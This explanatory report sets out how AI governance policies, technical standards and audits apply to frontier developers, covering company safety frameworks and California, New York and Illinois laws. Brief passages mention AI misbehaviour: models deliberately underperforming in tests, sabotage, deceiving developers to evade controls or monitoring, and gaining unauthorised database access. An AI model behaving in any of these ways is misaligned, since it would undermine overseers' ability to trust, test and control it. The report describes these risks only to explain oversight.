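# Governance policies and technical standards for AI developers: what they require and how they are audited

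## What are governance policies, standards and audits?

A governance policy is a company's written commitment on how it will manage the risks of what it builds. A technical standard is a set of requirements that experts from many organisations have agreed on and that any company may adopt. An audit is a systematic check of evidence against stated requirements by someone independent of the work being checked. Aviation, food production and finance have used all three for decades, but their use for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is much more recent. Most of the relevant documents date from 2023 or later, and since 2025 several laws have made parts of them legally binding. Those laws use revenue and training compute, the amount of calculation needed to produce a model, to determine which companies they cover.

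The documents deal mainly with harms that a developer can cause or prevent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI developers, sorts these harms into deliberate misuse (such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon), unintended behaviour by the system, information security failures (such as theft of a model), and social effects (such as emotional dependence on a chatbot).

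### Policies, standards, laws and contracts

A company writes its own governance policy and can change it. For frontier developers, the main example is the safety framework, a published policy in which the company describes which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if risk reaches specified levels.

Many people write a standard together, following a formal procedure. The most important standards bodies here are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish many computing standards jointly. In their drafting rules, ISO/IEC (2021) state that a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. The obligation usually comes from a law or contract that refers to the standard. A law binds everyone in its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, while a contract binds the parties who signed it.

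These documents often refer to one another, and how binding a provision is depends on what else refers to it. The European Union's AI Act leaves much technical detail to standards, which the European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), those bodies take guidance from existing international texts such as ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A law can also refer to a company's own policy. California requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that breaks its own commitments can also break the law. A customer can require in a purchase contract that the supplier hold a certificate for a security standard, which makes a voluntary standard binding between them.

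### How a requirement is worded

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A requirement must be objectively verifiable, and anyone claiming conformity must meet it without deviation. For example, if a standard says "The developer shall test each model for its ability to assist cyberattacks before release," a developer that skips the test cannot claim to conform. If the standard said "should" instead, the developer could skip the test and still claim conformity.

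A company still takes some risk if it ignores a recommendation written with the weaker verb. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warn that a judge or contract partner may decide that the company knew of the recommendation and had to follow it.

The drafting rules of ISO/IEC also forbid wording that nobody can verify, such as "sufficiently strong". Drafters may not specify a product's reliability unless a known test could confirm it in a reasonably short time. Much AI policy would break these rules. In 2023, for example, a White House announcement recorded AI companies' promise to develop "robust technical mechanisms" for telling users when content is AI-generated. It named watermarking as an example but gave no measure of robustness.

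It also matters whether a requirement applies to a product or a process. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates product requirements with a water pipe. Such a requirement can set the pressure the pipe must withstand and leave the material to the manufacturer, or it can prescribe copper of a certain gauge, which rules out stainless steel however well steel would perform. A process requirement covers how the manufacturer works, such as whether it keeps records of failed batches or who can authorise shipping one. Management system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality, consist largely of process requirements.

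For an AI model, a product requirement might limit the share of dangerous requests that the model answers in a fixed test. A process requirement might make the developer run that test before every release and have a named officer sign off on the result. Without such a limit, a developer could follow the whole procedure and still release a dangerous model.

ISO/IEC tell drafters to prefer tests on the finished product, but make an exception for goods such as pressure vessels, where someone has to inspect the manufacturing process. AI models seem similar to pressure vessels in this respect. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour that testers find in a model is only a lower bound on the worst it can do. As long as this holds, testing the finished model cannot establish whether it is safe, so evidence of how the developer built and guarded it is also needed.

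### From a test to a certificate

In AI, an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It produces a finding, for example that a model solved 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, but does not establish whether that result is acceptable. Similarly, Carnahan and Phelps write that test reports in general can be evidence for a statement that a product conforms, but are not themselves such statements.

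ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the reference vocabulary for auditing, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating that information objectively to determine how far the thing fulfils specified requirements. Someone has to specify the requirements before the audit begins so that the auditor knows what information to collect. A requirement is a criterion if it is precise enough for evidence to show whether a company meets it. An auditor who finds an unmet criterion records a nonconformity.

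Certification is a written statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard. When a company issues the statement about itself, it is called a declaration. The certifier may repeat its checks at intervals to keep the certificate valid, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Accreditation is a statement by an accreditation body that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial and works consistently. An AI developer can obtain a certificate from an accredited certifier, but the accreditation is an assessment of the certifier only.

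Testing a model differs from auditing its developer. Suppose a company's safety framework promises that it will test every model's ability to help with biological weapons and release none until a safety committee has read the results. An outside laboratory tests the new model for two weeks and reports that it scores below the company's threshold, the level at which the framework requires extra protection. This evaluation doesn't establish whether the company released the version the laboratory tested, whether the committee met before the launch, or whether the company was already using a stronger, untested model internally. An auditor would investigate these questions by comparing version records, reading the committee's minutes and interviewing staff. But an audit that checks only whether the company kept its promises can miss a dangerous model if the company set its threshold too high.

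Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole system or company from one part examined in isolation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how aviation audits work. External, independent auditors follow a traceable process under a recognised standard. They avoid abstraction errors by testing evidence at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. By the same rule, a promise about how an AI company behaves needs evidence about the company as a whole.

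Much of what is called AI auditing does not yet work this way. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that dealt with audits of AI systems beyond the model alone. Nearly two thirds of the 58 proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one, and the review found large gaps between these documents as a group and traditional expectations of an audit. The sample is limited evidence about frontier developers in particular, since healthcare was its largest field of application, but it is a good reason to check what somebody did before accepting that it was an audit.

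### Who does the checking, and the comparison with financial audit

Checks also differ by who carries them out, as with company accounts. In a first-party check, a firm's own internal auditors go through its books. In a second-party check, the examiner has an interest as a user, such as a large customer looking at the firm's finances before signing a long supply contract. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the firm and has no such interest, such as an outside audit firm that examines the accounts and signs an opinion on them. For an AI developer, the equivalents would be its own compliance staff, a hospital group testing a model before buying it, and an external auditor.

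It is not always obvious which category a check belongs to. Under ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who performs an internal audit on a company's behalf and under its control is doing a first-party check. Investors also count as first parties, which is awkward in an industry where large cloud companies own stakes in developers whose models they resell. Governments are hard to classify because ISO/IEC give regulators who enforce consumer protection law as an example of a second party, while NIST lists government separately, as having a unique role where a check relates to regulation.

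Brundage and colleagues think AI auditing can borrow a good deal from financial auditing, which shows that outsiders can examine highly sensitive records and publish a conclusion that others rely on. They compare the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, to a financial statement. They compare the developer's safety and security measures to a company's internal controls, the procedures an auditor tests to see whether they work.

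They also take warnings from it. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which left the auditor checking work it had helped design. Even honest auditors promise only "reasonable assurance", a justified but limited confidence that the accounts are right, whereas the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud.

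Unlike financial auditing, AI auditing has no settled standards. In finance, standard-setting bodies have written accounting rules that define, for example, what counts as revenue, and a company and its auditor both work from them. In AI, Brundage and colleagues report that organisations differ substantially over what makes a capability dangerous and how much risk is acceptable, and that the criteria for passing or failing an evaluation often remain implicit. *Can AI be Auditable?* likewise finds a lack of robust metrics and standards for auditing AI.

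An auditor can still assess a developer against its own policy and the law. But a company can then make its audit easy by promising little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only that it "thought about safety before deploying this system", and confirming such a claim is of limited value. They propose that auditors also apply industry best practice, including practice that nobody has formally written down. This closes the loophole, but it also means the auditor helps decide what the rules are, which in finance is largely the job of other bodies.

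AI systems also keep changing after an audit ends, so an auditor's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, whereas a financial audit of last year's accounts covers a period that is already over.

### From principles to laws

The first documents of this kind were statements of ethics. The Asilomar principles of 2017, Google's AI principles of 2018 and the OECD's of 2019 committed their signatories to values such as fairness, transparency and accountability, but mostly included no test for whether a signatory had broken them. Google's list contained one fairly concrete pledge, not to build AI for weapons, which the company dropped in 2025.

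Governments then began asking companies for promises about their conduct. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined in September. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. They also agreed to help outsiders report vulnerabilities and to publicly describe their systems' capabilities and limitations.

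These commitments were closer to being checkable, and researchers later scored the companies on them, but important details were left unspecified. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien noted that the July text did not explain how the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, would affect the decision to release it. A company could find serious problems and release the model anyway without breaking an explicit promise. The pledge to mark AI-generated content covered sound and images but apparently not text. Ee and O'Brien also doubted that the commitments would have much force without legislation.

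The next round of commitments, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, partly linked testing to decisions about whether to develop or deploy a model. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025, and to set its own thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

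The EU then adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the law began to apply to makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. California and New York enacted laws on frontier developers later that year. Illinois has gone further and will require an annual outside audit from 1 January 2027.

Companies have continued to make voluntary promises alongside the laws. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump that provides for external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 December as the deadline for hiring them. According to the accord, in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

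## What do AI developers' own safety policies commit them to?

A safety framework sets out what a developer will do in response to its test results. Besides the risks, thresholds and protections, it usually covers who decides on release, what the company will publish and how the company can amend the document. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies from companies as different as Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean internet firm Naver.

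Three leading developers' frameworks show how these parts work in practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

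### Which risks the companies track

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks a capability closely only if the capability could plausibly lead to such a harm and OpenAI can measure it. The harm must also have been out of reach with the tools available around 2021, and must be either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI took these criteria partly from Meta's framework.

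OpenAI currently sets capability thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It also studies some capabilities without setting thresholds for them, such as a model's ability to deliberately underperform in tests or to help build nuclear weapons.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. It gives no figure for casualties or damage. Its table of thresholds covers known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, automated research, and AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out catastrophic sabotage. The table has no threshold for cyberattacks.

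The companies also disagree about whether their frameworks should cover persuasion. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now addresses it through rules on how people may use its products. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers. An auditor who checked each company only against its own framework would look for this risk at Google but not at OpenAI.

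### Thresholds and tests

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps a novice with only basic relevant training make a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention.

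Anthropic's two biological thresholds address similar risks. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic estimates that only hundreds of people have the necessary expertise.

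Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, so developers rely on substitutes. OpenAI runs automated tests of knowledge and problem-solving, and for each one it sets a score that suggests a model may have reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can order deeper work such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. The group then uses all the evidence, rather than any single score, to judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

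Two other companies in METR's comparison used different criteria in 2025. Meta started from specific catastrophic outcomes and asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about. Before releasing a model, xAI required it to answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous biology and chemistry questions in a fixed test. An outsider with access to the test could check xAI's criterion quite easily, but how often a model answers such questions is a poor guide to how much help a skilled attacker could get from it.

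OpenAI promises to run its automated tests before every external release of a frontier model. It also promises to test agents it uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier, and to reconsider existing models if it changes the conditions of use, for example by publishing a model's weights. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

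Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. Staff could therefore be using such a model for a month or more before outsiders learn of the risk.

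Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, as it did in its first policy in 2023. In October 2024 it began requiring an argument that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or exaggerate known ones. Its testers can now use better methods as they appear, but it is harder for outsiders to show that the company should have declared a threshold crossed.

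### What a company must do when a model crosses a threshold

| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known biological weapons | Security to its "High" standard, and safeguards against misuse before external release | Protections at least as strong as its existing ones |
| Helping experts make new biological weapons | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security | Extend existing protections to more uses of the model, and advise policymakers on specific threats |
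| Automating AI research | Security to its "High" standard at the lower threshold; halt further development at the upper one | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment tests, stronger red-teaming and externally reviewed Risk Reports |

Anthropic calls its existing protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. They include classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous content. The company also pays outsiders who find ways around these classifiers, and restricts access to the model's weights. Since May 2025, its ASL-3 security standard has not required protection against attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level comes from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that an employee stealing the model is less likely to cause this.

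For the higher biological threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to level 4 on the five-level scale of RAND, a US research institute, but does not promise to reach that level itself. Google DeepMind also ties security levels to capabilities, and its April 2026 revision introduced a stricter standard called Security Level 2+, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

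OpenAI's duty to halt development is the most demanding commitment in either company's column. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI writes itself. The framework also requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risks during development, so writing the standard would not be enough, but OpenAI would still judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

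OpenAI first faced this threshold in August 2026, when it found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some training of Astra continued under stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. The framework does not define "halt further development" precisely enough to settle whether continued training under stronger protection would breach it.

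### Automated AI research in two frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic both worry that AI could speed up AI research so much that new dangers would appear faster than people could find and manage them, but they define the point at which this becomes dangerous differently.

A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the upper threshold if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a full generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks). In the second case, the faster pace must hold for several months.

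Anthropic has one threshold, which it can reach in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities progress at double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The second also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the speed-up and that further acceleration seems likely.

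Anthropic uses a calculation to illustrate a doubling of the rate of progress. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, effective computing power grows ninefold. At twice the rate, two years of progress would fit into one, and the increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would be a weaker condition, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

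Anthropic's threshold therefore requires a smaller speed-up than OpenAI's upper one, twofold instead of fivefold, although the companies measure from different starting points. In July 2026 Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only made up for a chip shortage that would otherwise have halved the rate of progress. AI would be doing a large share of the work in that case, but progress would not be accelerating.

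The definition still leaves much to judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before the filing, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold.

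This matters because some of Anthropic's duties apply only to a "highly capable" model, which it defines as a model it concludes has crossed the threshold. A finding about future models leaves room to argue that these duties have not yet begun. Crossing the threshold also does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop developing models. OpenAI's rules, by contrast, would require a company that reached OpenAI's upper threshold to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

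### Who decides on release, and what the public learns

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the Risk Report and make decisions about development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint some of the company's directors.

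Neither company gives an outside evaluator the power to block a release. Google DeepMind added a section on governance in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the section as thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its evaluations in each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead. If a model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI also promises to describe the safeguards. It can summarise or redact this material to protect safety or intellectual property. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

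In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, as well as report test results. For example, the misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims that readers can judge separately, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. The section also includes an assessment by Claude, the company's own model, of the reasoning about its risks.

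Anthropic promises to disclose where it has redacted a report, and it gives the full text to at least 200 employees. It must obtain an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would prevent a reader from meaningfully judging the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewer. Reviewers may publish their criticisms as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

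### How firm the promises are

The frameworks mix duties with plans and hopes, and the verbs help to tell them apart. Some of Anthropic's duties are unconditional. It "will publish" a Risk Report every three to six months and "will maintain or improve" its existing protections. OpenAI likewise promises that every covered model "undergoes" automated tests before deployment. An auditor could record a breach if either company failed to do these things.

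Other duties apply only under certain conditions. OpenAI writes that it does "not deploy" a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, and that it will "halt" development at its Critical threshold. Anthropic "will delay" development and deployment in certain situations that depend on its competitors. To find a breach, an auditor must first show that the condition applied, but the company itself usually decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

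Much of the remaining text consists of aims. Anthropic "will work toward" regular outside review, "aim to minimize" redactions and "strive to avoid" weakening its goals merely because it cannot meet them. OpenAI will have third parties test models that it thinks need closer study, but only "when available and feasible". In *Frontier safety*, Google DeepMind says it involves external parties "where required or appropriate".

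A firm verb is of limited use if the rest of the sentence is vague. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk would probably fail the ISO/IEC drafting rule against wording that nobody can verify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

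Conversely, a non-binding goal can be easy to check. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company describes as public targets, not hard commitments. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding, by 1 January 2027, at least as many serious ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with reward programmes that it ran between April and September. An auditor could examine that comparison much more easily than a claim that risk is "sufficiently" low.

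### What happens if a rival does less

Both companies consider what they should do if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The argument for relaxing their own safeguards in this case is that those safeguards would no longer prevent much harm. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from company B, company A's filters mostly inconvenience its legitimate users.

OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its requirements secretly, but the least careful company can still lower the standard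 for others, since OpenAI's safeguards only need to be stronger than that company's.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's conduct could therefore influence a release without any formal change in requirements, and OpenAI does not have the same duty to acknowledge this publicly.

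Anthropic commits to hold itself to a higher standard in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary.

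The first condition fails if a rival is close behind, and the second fails if even one relevant competitor is careless or too secretive to assess. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Outside these cases, Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. If it does so while the industry's overall risk is high, it must use the Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and to describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

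### How companies change their policies, and the dispute over Anthropic's version 3

A company can usually change its framework quickly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text and a record of what changed by the day it takes effect, but need not give advance notice. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and revised the threshold for automated research in two of the four updates after the February rewrite. An auditor therefore has to work out which version applied when each decision was made.

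A company may also fail to update its framework in time. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. When it found in August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level, it was still working on the revision. This did not break a firm promise, because OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to finish the revision first.

The most disputed change is version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic described the earlier version 2.2, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter demands are mostly in the second group,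 and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic justifies this as a response to a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can secure the result that all of them want. It argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

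Critics saw the new policy as a major retreat. One commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic had clearly presented the old policy as unconditional and had stated when it would pause. The commenter said that if Anthropic had always meant to be bound only when others accepted equivalent policies, it could have written that from the start. The objection is serious because a promise to stop is most useful when a developer has the most to lose by stopping, which is when its competitors carry on.

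The earlier promise had an exception. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the option of lowering its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection. In version 3, Anthropic's dependence on what competitors do became part of the policy's basic structure.

Version 3 also drops detailed lists of protections for future models. Anthropic found such lists too rigid, and now sets out what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company has put a listed protection in place, but judging whether an argument is "strong" is more subjective. Anthropic warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

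In other respects the new policy requires more. It adds the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, and Anthropic must now explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. This gives outsiders more evidence for criticising the company, but the critics are right that its commitment to stop is weaker. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Under version 2.2 an outsider could have argued that inadequate safeguards obliged Anthropic to stop, but under version 3.4 that argument can be made mainly in the few situations where the policy ties a delay to what competitors are doing.

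## What do laws and government agreements require of developers?

Until 2025, a developer that weakened or ignored its safety framework faced little more than criticism. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, although some of these requirements have not yet taken effect. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks, and many have signed a code of practice that explains how to do this. The US federal government has no comparable law and has relied mainly on voluntary agreements.

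California acted first, when its governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes this history. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Much of the wording is identical in all three laws.

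*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence about the risks, which can inform stricter laws later.

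### Which companies and harms the state laws cover

A company is a frontier developer under all three laws if it has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Most of the duties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses in California and New York mention only large developers. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue could therefore neglect these duties without risking a fine under those clauses.

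The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
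- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. A company that wrote its policy for larger disasters also needs to show how it handles smaller ones. But the legal definition leaves out many harms people associate with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It also excludes information already publicly available in similar form.

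### What a developer must write and publish

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the developer's approach to ten matters. Six correspond to parts of existing safety frameworks: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, reviews before release, use of outside assessors, security for unreleased model weights, and responses to incidents. The framework must also cover how the company takes account of recognised standards, when it updates the document, what internal arrangements ensure that staff carry it out, and how the company manages risks from models it uses only internally.

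California requires a company's framework to describe how it "approaches" ten matters but sets no standard for those approaches. For example, the company must describe how it sets its thresholds but can set them wherever it likes. New York's version, published by the New York State Senate (2026), covers the same ten matters but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This stronger wording gives New York officials better grounds for rejecting a vague framework.

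In each state the company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore work under a revised policy for up to a month before the public sees it. Anthropic's promise to publish changes by the day they take effect is stricter.

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. A large developer must use the report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. Illinois also requires these summaries in machine-readable form.

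Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Models used internally can pose risks before release, so large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. California lets the company choose a different reasonable schedule, but officials in New York and Illinois must agree to one.

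New York and Illinois also require a form of registration. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement that names its major owners and contact persons. It must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. New York can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The state's new AI office, part of its Department of Financial Services, can write further rules on reporting and publication.

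### When a developer must report an incident

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

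The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm caused by a catastrophic risk. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

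Under these definitions, a developer would not have to report the theft of its best model's weights if nobody had yet used the stolen copy to hurt anyone, even though early warning would be most useful at this stage. Singer and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such a break-in would also usually fall outside the definition unless it caused grave harm or involved deceiving the developer. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

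The public will learn even less, because incident reports are exempt from the states' freedom of information laws. Each state will publish anonymised summaries, beginning in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing staff who handle these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on any investigation. New York's amended act has no such provisions.

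### The European Union's rules

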